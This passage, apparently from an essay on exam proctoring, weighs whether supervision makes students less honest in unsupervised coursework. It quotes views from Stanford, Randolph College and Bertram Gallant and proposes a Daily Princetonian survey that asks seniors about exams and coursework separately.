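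On Bicchieri's account, if students take the arrival of proctors as a sign that cheating is common, conditional followers may become less honest in work that nobody watches, such as problem sets. Princeton's memo could have this effect by itself, since it tells students that many people think cheating in exams is widespread.

But supervision could also reassure students. A student who would rather be honest, but worries about falling behind classmates who cheat, has less reason to worry when the exam is supervised. One Stanford student said proctoring felt like "more of a fair level playing field". Randolph College lets students choose whether to take a test in a supervised room, and Tatum has heard from many who like to do so because nobody can then accuse them of cheating. Bertram Gallant thinks it is unfair to expect students to resist AI and monitor others while taking an exam, and calls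 proctoring a "gift" to them.

These views come from a few students, were passed on by people who mostly favor proctoring, and concern the exam itself. They don't show whether students who take supervised exams become more or less honest in their other work. The Daily Princetonian could help answer this by asking seniors about cheating in in-class exams and coursework separately. If cheating fell in exams but rose in coursework after July 2026, supervision would have moved some of it instead of preventing it.
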